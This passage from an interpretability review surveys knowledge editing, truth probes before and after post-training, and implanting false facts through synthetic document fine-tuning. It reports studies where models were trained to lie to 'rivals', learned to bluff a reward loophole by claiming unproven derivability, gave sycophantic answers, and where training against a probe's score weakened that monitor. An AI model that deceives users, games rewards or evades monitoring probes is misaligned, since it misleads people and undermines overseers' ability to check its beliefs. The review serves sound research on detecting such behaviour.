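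Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vector with the best edit they could train for each set of heads. Random sets now did about as well as the chosen set, and both came close to an edit trained without restricting which heads it could use. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy. The chosen heads had looked special mainly because the fixed vector was a crude edit. The chosen heads did keep a slight advantage when Wang and Veitch scored the probabilities of fixed answers instead of newly written ones. They consider it possible that those heads matter for what the model "knows", but caution that this isn't rigorous evidence.

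### Fact lookup and output components

The studies above judged edits mainly by the model's outputs. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used stricter tests and found that it does matter which components are edited.

Guo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of components involved in recalling a fact. Fact-lookup components are feed-forward modules that add a subject's attributes, such as the Space Needle's city, to its representation. Extraction components later select the attribute relevant to the prompt and turn it into an answer. Methods that rank components by their effect on the output, including causal tracing, tend to select extraction components. Guo and colleagues expected edits to those components to leave the original knowledge in place, so the model could still use it to answer another type of question.

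Their main dataset lists 1,567 athletes and the sport each plays. To find the lookup modules, they trained probes to read the sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where probe accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this method, so they first found the components that write the answer and then the feed-forward modules that supply those components with information.

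They then fine-tuned three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. Each run could change only the chosen components, and the main methods had equal numbers of trainable weights. Three tests followed:

- **Another format.** The researchers asked about the same athletes in multiple-choice form. Models with edited lookup modules chose the new sport far more often than the others, by more than 40%.
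- **Relearning.** They retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested the other half. After edits to components that causal tracing had picked, as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information came back. After lookup edits, about 20% did.
- **Probes.** They trained probes on athletes whose sport had not changed and applied them to the edited ones. After edits guided by effects on the output, the early layers still carried the true sport almost perfectly. After lookup edits, the probes found the new sport earlier and more consistently.

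This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues. Guo and colleagues also find that causal tracing is a poor guide, and that editing where it points often works no better than updating the whole model. The two studies differ mainly in how they measure success. Hase and colleagues measured the probability of the new answer to the edited prompt, and their paraphrases kept the same format. Guo and colleagues measured whether the new fact carried over to another format, whether the old fact returned after a little retraining, and whether the activations still contained the old fact. Two edits that both score 99% on Hase and colleagues' measure can differ widely on these tests, which are closer to the criteria of generality, robustness and internal representation.

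The two studies' edits also aren't comparable, because Hase and colleagues mostly used ROME on one matrix at a time, while Guo and colleagues fine-tuned several modules together.

The athlete experiment used similar probes to choose the lookup layers and to evaluate the edits, which gives lookup edits an unfair advantage on that test. The multiple-choice test on CounterFact avoids this problem, and lookup edits did best there as well. However, most methods performed about equally when the task was to switch every player of one sport to golf.

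*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) also argues that matching the target output is too weak a test. It has the model choose between the old and new answers, with an "uncertain" option in one version.

### How the old fact resurfaces

An edit can be almost perfect on direct questions and still fail when the context changes. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "superficial editing" for this. In its example, a model edited to name a new US president gives the new name when asked directly, but reverts to the previous president if the prompt mentions him first. Similarly, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris might put it back in Seattle after reading a passage about Seattle.

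Xie and colleagues tested this by placing text about the old answer before the question. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both ROME and AlphaEdit, a newer method that writes into early feed-forward modules, changed the answer to the direct question every time. When an encyclopedia summary of the old answer came first, the model returned to that answer in 55% of cases for ROME and 73% for AlphaEdit. These rates overstate how common the problem is, because Xie and colleagues kept only facts whose old answers had already returned after an edit by at least one of three methods.

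They then looked for where the old answer came from. At the last token of the subject, the added text weakened the new answer in the early layers, but the new answer still ranked above the old one. In later layers, at the end of the prompt, certain attention heads added the old answer, and it overtook the new one. Silencing those heads in models edited with ROME lowered the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new one's from 16% to 21%. The heads were therefore part of the cause, though the old answer usually remained more likely.

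This suggests that the old fact survives in later layers that the edit did not change. But the added text always mentioned the old answer, so those heads may have been copying it from the prompt instead of retrieving it from memory. Testing with text that mentions a third answer would help separate the two explanations.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, recovered old answers without mentioning them in the prompt. They edited thousands of CounterFact facts with ROME and with MEMIT, a related method that edits many facts at once. Then they trained a mask that sets the same entries of an edited matrix to zero, whichever fact was edited. The mask had to make the original answers more likely than the new ones while removing as few weights as possible.

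The mask also worked on facts outside its training set. In three models, removing 4.5% to 15.3% of the edited matrix made the original answer more likely than the new one in 68% to 82% of unseen edits, compared with at most 7% before masking. A mask trained on other facts can't contain an old answer such as "Seattle", so that answer must come from weights that still hold it.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that these edits suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it. The edited matrix writes an unusually strong signal into the residual stream, and later layers attend to it so heavily that it outweighs the original retrieval. In GPT-2 XL, the unedited model gave the true answers an average probability of 0.045, while the model edited with ROME gave the false ones 0.87. When the researchers applied the mask before editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so the edits depend on the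 masked weights.

ROME changes a layer where the model is thought to look up facts, but on this account it works by overriding the answer. Similarly, the toy model's last update was an early change that altered only the first answer.

### The next step still reads the old entity

If the Space Needle is in Paris, then it is in France. To answer "In which country is the city where the Space Needle stands?", a model has to find the city and then the city's country. The city is called the bridge because it connects the two steps.

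Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, showed that the order of these steps limits where a fact can be useful. They tested questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". When the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge (John Lennon) became readable at about layer 8 on average, at the end of the phrase that describes him. The final answer (Yoko Ono) became readable at about layer 17, at the end of the prompt. The model failed some questions even though it had learned both facts. Copying an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one gave the model more layers to finish, and could correct up to 66% of these failures if the best layers were chosen for each question.

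*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) applied this to newly trained facts. After fine-tuning with LoRA in every layer, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters could state the new fact 97% to 100% of the time. They could also supply most of the facts needed for the second step. But without written reasoning, they answered only 30% of 213 two-step questions correctly, whereas they had answered 51% to 54% correctly on the same chains with their original facts. For example, one edit made Portugal the country where gelato originated. When asked for the capital of gelato's country of origin, the fine-tuned model answered "Rome" rather than "Lisbon".

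To see why, Shi measured the reading window, the range of layers in which the second step takes in the bridge. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the measurement had two parts:

- **Where reading starts.** Shi took a prompt that only described the bridge ("the country of citizenship of" some person) and replaced the state at the end of the description with the model's own state for the named country. At layers 2 to 10, this raised accuracy from 6% to as much as 20%. Writing the country's name in the prompt gave 34%. In later layers, the replacement lost its effect.
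- **Where reading ends.** Shi blocked all later tokens from attending to the bridge from a given layer upwards. Blocking from layer 22 preserved 86% of the correct answers, and blocking from layer 24 preserved 99%.

The window therefore starts in the early to middle layers and ends at layer 24. It ends at layer 18 in Llama-3-8B and at layer 26 in Qwen3-8B.

Shi next measured what the bridge looked like inside this window after fine-tuning. Let h be the bridge's state and e the original model's state when it reads the new entity by name:

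distance = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the median distance between the bridge state and the new entity's state was 0.70 before fine-tuning and 0.79 afterwards, where 0 means the states are identical, so the bridge had moved slightly away from the new entity. The share of questions in which the bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one rose from 23% to only 38%. After fine-tuning, the model could state the new fact, but in most cases the next step still used a state closer to the old entity.

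Patching supports this explanation and suggests that the second step was working but had been receiving the wrong input. When Shi replaced only the bridge's state with the state for the new entity, accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B rose from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

Shi's remedy, LEGIBLE, adds this distance to the training loss, so that training also pulls the bridge towards the new entity's state at the layer where reading ends. Another term keeps the bridges for other subjects where they were. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

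| Method | Bridge closer to new entity at layer 24 | Two-step questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the fact and paraphrases | 38% | 30% |
| The same plus written reasoning examples (CaKE) | 37% | 27% |
| AlphaEdit | 71% | 53% |
| LEGIBLE | 100% | 71% |

An answer counts as correct in these scores if the right name appears anywhere in it. The ranking stays the same under a stricter rule, with LEGIBLE at 50%, the original model at 35% on its own facts, and fine-tuning at 15%.

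The first and last rows bear on the layer hypothesis because both methods used the same LoRA adapters in all the layers. Ordinary fine-tuning could change the early layers, but it still left the bridge mostly as it was. The difference in results came from the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards only the right words at the output, and training can achieve that without changing the state that the next step uses.

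AlphaEdit gives the hypothesis some support, because it changes only early feed-forward modules and did much better on these questions than fine-tuning did. But its edits depend on the prompt naming the subject. When the edited fact was the second step, so that the question described its subject without naming it, the edited models answered only 2% to 12% correctly. In Xie and colleagues' robustness test, which used encyclopedia summaries, AlphaEdit's edits also reverted more often than any other method's.

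Late layers can also prevent a model from using a fact it has learned. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small 8-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts. The models learned every fact on its own but saw only some of them combined into chains. They could then complete a new chain only if its second fact had already served as a second step in training. When they failed, the lower layers had correctly identified the entity linking the two facts, but the upper layers had learned only to turn a finished answer into output, not to look up another fact. Training only the upper layers on those single facts, presented as internal states instead of words, substantially improved performance on the failed chains. In these small models, changing only late layers made existing facts usable in new inferences.

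## Truth probes before and after post-training

The editing studies followed single facts. Post-training changes a whole model at once, mostly with example conversations that teach it how to answer, and few of them aim at a particular fact. To find out whether this also changes what the model represents as true, researchers compare truth probes on the base model and its tuned version. (Whether such probes measure belief at all is a question for a later section.)

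### Refit probes, frozen probes and interventions

After fine-tuning, a researcher can apply the base model's truth probe unchanged (a frozen probe) to test whether the tuned model still encodes the truth in the same direction. Fitting a new probe on the tuned model's activations (a refit probe) tests whether the truth is still decodable. Testing whether the model's answer depends on what these probes detect requires an intervention, such as pushing the activations along the truth direction and checking whether the answer changes.

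Some invented numbers show how far the two probes can differ. Suppose true statements score 2 on average along some direction and false ones score −2, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, as along any other direction. The separation d′ is then 4. Now let fine-tuning turn the line between the two groups by 60° without moving them closer together. A refit probe turns with it and keeps the whole separation. A frozen probe keeps only the part that still lies along the old direction, which is half:

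4 × cos 60° = 2

| Effect of fine-tuning | Refit probe, AUC | Frozen probe, AUC | Frozen probe, accuracy with its old cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.998 | 98% |
| Direction turns by 60° | 0.998 | 0.921 | 84% |
| Direction turns by 120° | 0.998 | 0.079 | 16% |
| Both groups shift by +3 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 58% |

After a 120° rotation, the frozen probe usually ranks false statements above true ones, although the activations have lost no information. After a shift, it ranks the statements as well as before, but most false statements now score above its old cutoff, so it classifies them as true.

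In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem in the older BERT models: probe accuracy could rise or fall without a matching change in the model's linguistic knowledge.

### Plain facts

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers the broadest comparison of base and tuned models. It covers mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning alone, and after full post-training.

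The researchers first used a version of causal tracing to map which activations affect whether the model judges a statement true. Each test used a pair of statements that differ only in the subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The prompt gave four labelled examples and asked whether the last statement was true. The researchers patched one activation from the true statement into the run on the false one, rather than adding noise, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". They repeated this for every layer and token and averaged the results over many pairs to produce a map for each model.

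The maps of the base and tuned Llama models correlated at about 0.98 or more on all seven datasets, including one that contained only facts from the fine-tuning data. In every model, the influential activations were at the subject, the object and the last token.

Du and colleagues conclude from causal tracing that post-training does not change where a model stores its knowledge. But causal tracing locates activations, not weights, and Hase and colleagues found that it hardly predicts where an edit will work. Du and colleagues also set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the tracing maps from before and after post-training, which hides small differences. A few individual values still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

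Next they patched activations from each model into the other. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but the reverse often failed. Du and colleagues infer that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts usable and adds new ones that don't work in the base model. However, when Laubrock copied the tuned OLMo 2's encoding of negated statements into its base model, most of the improvement carried over.

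The truth direction also survived. Du and colleagues computed it at the last token of the prompt, as the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. They fitted it on five topics and tested it on a sixth:

| Topic | Base direction on base model | Tuned model's own direction | Base direction on tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translation | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
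| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical elements | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Diverse facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

These accuracies are for Llama-3.1-8B and its fully post-trained version. The base model's frozen direction was more accurate than the refit one on three topics and less accurate on the other three, never by more than 4 percentage points. Adding the base model's direction to the post-trained model's activations also flipped its true-or-false answers about as effectively as adding the post-trained model's own direction.

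The truth direction was nearly the same in the base and tuned models, but their refusal directions had little in common. Du and colleagues found the refusal directions in the same way, using harmful and harmless requests. The tuned Llama model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from the activations cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left it at 95%.

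This contrast fits the idea that post-training mostly teaches a model how to respond and leaves its beliefs unchanged. But post-training gave these models no evidence against facts such as which country Paris is in, so a stable truth direction doesn't show what would happen if training contradicted what a model had learned. The next section covers that case.

### Truth or the planned answer

In Du and colleagues' prompts, the right answer to a true statement is "TRUE". So whenever the model answers correctly, the statement's truth matches the answer the model is about to give, and a direction fitted at the last token could represent either one. The successful intervention doesn't show which, because pushing the activations towards the output "TRUE" would also flip the answer.

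*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly this ambiguity can mislead. In the paper's game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be either an ally or a rival. Reinforcement learning rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The prompt also assigned a letter to each answer, and the assignment changed from trial to trial, so the model couldn't succeed by linking each listener to a fixed letter. After training, the model lied to rivals every time.

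A probe fitted only on conversations with allies then got an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. One could easily take this to mean that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. But with allies, the truth and the required answer always agree, so the same probe is equally a probe for the required answer. With rivals the two are always opposite, and the probe's AUC for the required answer must be

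1 − 0.006 = 0.994

A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation separated the two bit values perfectly in the same activations. Its training set was about twice as large as the first probe's and, unlike the first probe's, included labelled lies. Even so, its success shows that the truth was still linearly decodable.

The prompt states the secret bit, so the better probe may have read a stored copy of it rather than something the model had inferred. In another version of the game, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes could read the stated bit by layer 4, but their accuracy on the inferred bit stayed at chance up to layer 16 and became perfect only in later layers. This is evidence against simple copying, although none of the models lied reliably in that version.

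The ambiguity also affects comparisons of frozen and refit probes. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen different instructions to deceive rivals, without changing any weights. Probes refit on conversations with allies under each instruction had AUCs between 0.08 and 1.00 on conversations with rivals, while a single frozen probe had AUCs between 0.875 and 1.00. For one instruction, the refit probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials, though both were perfect on new conversations with allies. So the rule that a refit probe keeps whatever separation remains holds only if the examples used to fit it distinguish the truth from the model's answer.

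Frozen probes can also be unreliable. When Jayabahu applied a direction from the game with a stated bit to inferred bits, the AUC fell as low as 0.282, while refit probes reached 1.00.

Laubrock's negated statements also avoid the problem, because the base version of Apertus tended to rank them in the wrong order. Probes at the last token separated true from false perfectly both before and after post-training, which they could not have done by only reading the model's upcoming answers. This is better evidence than a stable direction in models that answer correctly, though it concerns only short statements about cities and countries.

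Probes that compare two tuned models can detect a signal even less related to truth. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) used LoRA to train one version of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. In four of the five, a linear probe perfectly separated the two versions' activations within the first three layers. But a control experiment showed that LoRA training alone leaves a recognisable trace from layer 1, whatever the training data contain, with AUCs of about 0.99 to 1.00.

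If an adapter only added the same vector to every activation, a probe could identify the tuned model every time without any information about truth. In many of the experiments by Wang and colleagues, adapters did little more than add such a vector.

Further measurements suggested that the signal related to wrong answers was largely separate from this trace. But the signal was fragile, since the probe's performance fell to near chance when Zolfaghari rephrased the questions. Steering the models along the probe's direction was inconclusive, because pushes strong enough to change behaviour also made the text less fluent. A safer design fits the probe on true and false statements within one model, because a trace shared by all of that model's activations can't distinguish true statements from false ones.

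### Sycophantic answers

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a larger effect of post-training than Du and colleagues did. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and descriptions of behaviour that people consider right or wrong. They also collected sycophantic lies by asking a model a multiple-choice science question, then asking it again with a short biography in which the user claimed to be an expert and named a preferred answer. If the model gave up its first answer to agree with the user, they counted the new answer as a lie.

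In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe fitted on any one of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four but almost entirely failed on sycophantic lies, with an AUC of about 0.55. A probe fitted on all the datasets together worked on all of them, including the sycophantic lies. The model therefore has directions that indicate truth across all these settings, but probes fitted on one kind of statement tend to miss them.

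Base models showed a smaller gap. Probes fitted on definitions, facts, logic and fiction had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Results for Qwen models were similar. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from that of other falsehoods, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

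This is consistent with the stable truth direction, because Du and colleagues compared one kind of statement across two models, while Ying and colleagues compared different kinds within each model. The direction for plain facts can stay the same while the direction for sycophantic answers turns away from it.

The labels also differ between the two studies. In one they mark whether a statement in the prompt is true, and in the other whether the model has abandoned its own earlier answer. A model can abandon an answer without changing its representation of the fact. The fall from 0.74 to about 0.6 is therefore evidence that post-training changed how models represent their own false answers to a user, but not that they came to believe the user.

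Pandey found that largely the same attention heads respond to wrong statements in both situations. This is compatible with the separation, because the same heads can write along partly different directions. The success of the joint probe also suggests that the two situations share some of the signal.

Ying and colleagues also show why the angle between two probes can be misleading. The activations in their data had 8,192 dimensions but varied along fewer than 100 of them. Two probes may differ greatly in the remaining dimensions without this affecting how they rank statements. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and two probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The probes are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. Weighting each dimension by its variance gives

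(100 − 1) / (100 + 1) = 0.98

and the two probes do rank statements almost identically. In Ying and colleagues' data, this weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred to a new dataset, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The calculation of what a frozen probe loses in a 60° turn assumed equal variance in every direction, and real activations don't have that.

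### After reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can push a model into giving the same answer to every problem. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested whether such a model still represents the difference between problems that call for different answers. In the main task, a logic puzzle, the model gets some facts, some rules and a goal, and must determine whether the goal follows. It answers "DERIVABLE" with a proof, or "UNDERIVABLE" with a list of everything that does follow.

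The reward had a deliberate loophole. Answering "DERIVABLE" without a valid proof always earned b, while answering "UNDERIVABLE" earned r only if a checker accepted the model's list. If the model writes an acceptable list with probability p, an honest answer to an underivable problem earns pr on average and a bluff earns b. For the simpler version of the puzzle, p was 0.77 before training, so with r = 1 and b = 0.9, for example, an honest answer would earn 0.77 on average and a bluff 0.9. In most runs where bluffing initially earned more, the models stopped admitting that goals were underivable, though some improved their lists fast enough to recover.

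The researchers fitted a linear probe on the starting model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. It still ranked derivable problems above underivable ones, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99. But at its original cutoff, it classified 55% to 98% of the underivable problems as derivable, as the models now did. In models that ended up honest, it was 91% to 99.6% accurate at the same cutoff.

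The collapse thus seems to have come more from a shift along the old direction than from a change in the direction itself. Training had moved the models' representations of underivable problems past the cutoff, but these problems still scored lower than the derivable ones. Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the models had stopped reporting the truth but still represented it. Reinforcement learning could change every weight in these models, so a restriction on where updates could go does not explain why the distinction survived.

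The meaning of the shifted scores is less clear. If the starting model mostly answered correctly, its probe is ambiguous in the same way as one fitted only on allies in Jayabahu's game, and may partly measure the model's tendency to answer "DERIVABLE". Training could have raised that tendency for all underivable problems while leaving it highest for derivable ones, which would produce this pattern of scores. Either way, the activations still distinguish the two kinds of problem, which we wouldn't expect if the model had simply learned to ignore the question. But we can't tell from this whether the model still uses the distinction.

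Reinforcement learning can change the direction a probe finds. Bottman and Oblomkov cite Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, who compared the direction that separates reasoning problems from questions of factual recall in the small Qwen3-0.6B and in a public version trained by reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Averaged over layers, the cosine between the two directions was 0.453, an angle of about 63°. The change was greatest in the middle of the network, where the cosine fell to 0.17. Probes fitted separately to each model still separated the two kinds of question perfectly.

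This is close to the 60° turn in the example, but it concerns the type of question, not truth. A classifier that used only the words in the questions had an AUC of 0.99, so the probes may have needed little more than vocabulary. Many directions separate the classes when a task is this easy. In some middle layers of the base model alone, two standard methods gave directions about 43° apart, although both separated the questions almost perfectly. Part of the angle between two fitted probes can therefore come from which of several equally good directions each probe uses.

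The two studies differ in the model, the training and the property they probed, so they don't show when a direction will rotate. Training that penalises a model according to a probe's score puts extra pressure on the direction to rotate. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that the original probe stayed largely reliable only if the training didn't directly adjust the activations to lower that score.

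### Whether the answer uses the representation

A direction that predicts truth accurately can still be poor at changing a model's answers. In Jayabahu's trained Gemma model, the probe fitted on both allies and rivals decoded the secret bit perfectly, but pushing activations along its direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In a model instructed rather than trained to lie, the probe fitted on allies alone influenced the answers more than the more accurate probe did. Ying and colleagues similarly found that directions specific to one kind of truth raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while the general direction slightly lowered its performance.

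Neither result proves that the models' answers don't depend on truth. Adding the same vector on every trial favours one answer regardless of the facts, and answers may depend on truth in a more complicated way than adding one vector can reveal. A better test is to replace one represented belief with another and check whether the answer changes only when it should.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this. Its models recommend flights to a user over five rounds and must infer from the user's choices how much price, duration, departure time and stops matter. The correct beliefs about the user follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. The main experiments compared two fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2 9B. One learned to imitate the recommendations of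 a program that applies Bayes' rule, including the reasonable mistakes it made when it had little evidence, and the other learned from the user's actual choices. The first copy made the same recommendation as the program 84% of the time, and the second did so 69% of the time.

In both models, probes could decode beliefs about the user from the middle layers onwards. The researchers then blended in the average activations for a different belief, across eight layers and 33 tokens. They scored how often the recommendation correctly changed or stayed the same, where guessing would score 0.50. The model trained on the program's recommendations scored 0.77, and the other scored 0.52. In the upper layers of the higher-scoring model, the same intervention had no effect because the recommendation no longer depended on the belief, although probes could still decode it there.

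The second model's beliefs seem to have been better than its choices suggested. When Tsvilodub and colleagues fed each model's decoded beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight, agreement with the program rose from 69% to 78% for the second model, but only from 84% to 86% for the first. Replacing the second model's belief activations with the first model's raised its score on the intervention test from 0.52 to 0.61, still well below 0.77, so training had affected both the beliefs and the readout.

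These are beliefs about a user that the model forms during a conversation, not facts stored in its weights. But the comparison is unusually well controlled, because the two copies started from the same weights and went through the same fine-tuning procedure. As in Shi's comparison of two losses with identical adapters, the difference in what the training rewarded led the models to differ in how well they used what they represented.

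## Training a model to assert something false

The flight experiment's design can also test false claims. Researchers keep the type of update fixed, vary the training data, and check whether a model that asserts a claim also believes it. If models with the same type of update assert a claim equally often but differ in how deeply they believe it, location alone can't determine whether training changes a belief or only a report.

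### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. They sorted the facts into four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | 5 | Syria's government quickly crushed the uprising of December 2024 |
| Recent events | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
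| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F |

Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. In the description for the cake fact, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact. One was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 that another model wrote. Another was AlphaEdit. They split each description into single-sentence claims and used AlphaEdit to write the claims into one feed-forward module, which they chose by causal tracing.

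Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) worked best. A language model writes 40,000 news articles, textbook passages, research papers and other documents that treat the false fact as true, and Llama learns to predict their text through a rank-64 LoRA adapter. Slocum and colleagues mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts and put a fixed tag at the start of every synthetic document. Without these two steps, the tuned models kept bringing up the false fact in unrelated conversations.

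### Using the false temperature

The tests of generality involved the baking temperature only indirectly. The model might be given a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven or a web page with a cake recipe. It might also be asked about consequences for heat safety in commercial bakery kitchens, or for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. A second language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one.

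Prompted models and SDF models used the false facts in all three kinds of test. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one detail or consequence of a story but not the rest. Every method did worst on the egregious facts, including the one about the cake, and even SDF models used these less consistently in practical tasks.

These scores leave out responses that the judge could not classify, so they can overstate how often a model uses a fact. Suppose 70 out of 100 maintenance estimates do not mention temperature, 24 assume the false temperature of 450°F, and 6 assume 350°F. The score is then 24/30, or 80%, although only 24% of the estimates used the false temperature.

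AlphaEdit's failure counts against a simple version of the layer hypothesis, in which a new fact becomes a belief once an edit writes it into a layer that stores facts. But AlphaEdit and SDF differ in much more than the layers they change, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of location. AlphaEdit links a subject to an object, such as "cake" to "450°F", and many claims in these stories don't fit that form. Slocum and colleagues found that if they kept a claim short, the model could not connect it to the rest of the story, and if they added context, the edit attached to the context instead of the subject. Adding many rewordings of each claim did not reliably help. SDF, by contrast, trained the model on millions of words of supporting text.

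### Arguing with the model

A model might use 450°F in a recipe but abandon that figure when challenged. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In other tests, they asked the models to find the error in a text that assumed the false claim, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

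Prompted models often abandoned the claim, and edited models did poorly throughout. SDF models mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade their opponent of it. Models again held egregiously false claims less firmly. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

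Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers implanted six facts, including the cake temperature, in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. In one example, the model acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. Models changed position during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The beliefs may be robust, or, as Slocum and colleagues suggest, training may never have taught these models to question their beliefs.

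Contradictory evidence weakened belief in the implanted facts more than argument did. Belief fell substantially when a fictional web search returned a detailed true account. But a search result supporting the false fact swayed the untrained model about as easily. The drop therefore seems to come more from how heavily these models rely on documents in their context than from any special weakness of implanted beliefs.

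A model could also pass many of these tests by role-playing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises this worry about SDF and points out that checking whether an implanted belief is real is much like checking any other belief of a model. Slocum and colleagues found some evidence against role-play by putting models in situations where a wrong answer would do real harm. An ordinary model instructed to pretend that a claim was true often stopped pretending, while SDF models kept to the subtle falsehoods and the false recent events much more often.

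### Two kinds of truth probe

The last criterion for belief is internal representation. For the standard test, Slocum and colleagues fitted a linear probe at layer 35 of the edited 80-layer model, using 200 true and false statements about which category a person, company or plant belongs to. They applied the probe to pairs of statements about the implanted fact, one false (450°F) and one true (350°F). A pair counted as a success only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false.

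SDF passed this test for most facts other than the most egregious. Prompting also passed, even though the prompted models stopped asserting the same claims under pressure. The standard probe evidently can't distinguish a lasting belief from a claim the model has accepted for one conversation.

The adversarial probe is harder to pass. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B by the same method, and added 20 topics on which they had not trained the model. They fitted a probe at layer 15 on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The probe is trained on examples that label implanted falsehoods as false, so it can use any feature those falsehoods share. If it correctly classifies the falsehood in a topic left out of its training, implanted falsehoods must have something in common that genuine knowledge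 lacks.

The probe detected most of the implanted facts. It failed on all the facts from after the training data ends and on three of the five recent events, which were linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge, at least for this kind of probe at this layer. It detected the subtle and egregious falsehoods even when the model defended them well in conversation.

The probe's ability to detect an implanted claim doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues broke the probe's direction down into more interpretable features. Some responded to falsehoods and conspiracy theories, as expected, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something was normal or unusual. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may partly have detected their excited tone.

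The researchers included the 20 implanted true facts to prevent a related error. Without them, a probe could succeed by recognising anything learned from synthetic documents. When they left these facts out, the probe classified more of the false recent events as false, and only two of the five were still mostly classified as true. The synthetic documents had therefore left a detectable trace in the model that was separate from whether their claims were true.

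### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show how strong such marks can be. They examined 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts through SDF. They ran each model and its original version on random web text, took the difference between their middle-layer activations, and averaged it over many texts for each of the first five token positions.

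This average difference revealed what the model had learned, even though the web text was unrelated to the training. For a small Gemma model trained on the cake documents, translating the difference into tokens gave words such as "culinary". When the difference was added to the activations while the model wrote a joke about a barista, the model produced something like a baking manual instead. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

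Minder and colleagues explain the trace as overfitting. Every training document is about cakes, so a model can predict them better if its activations always represent the concept of cakes. When they removed the trace, all three models they tested became worse at predicting the training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

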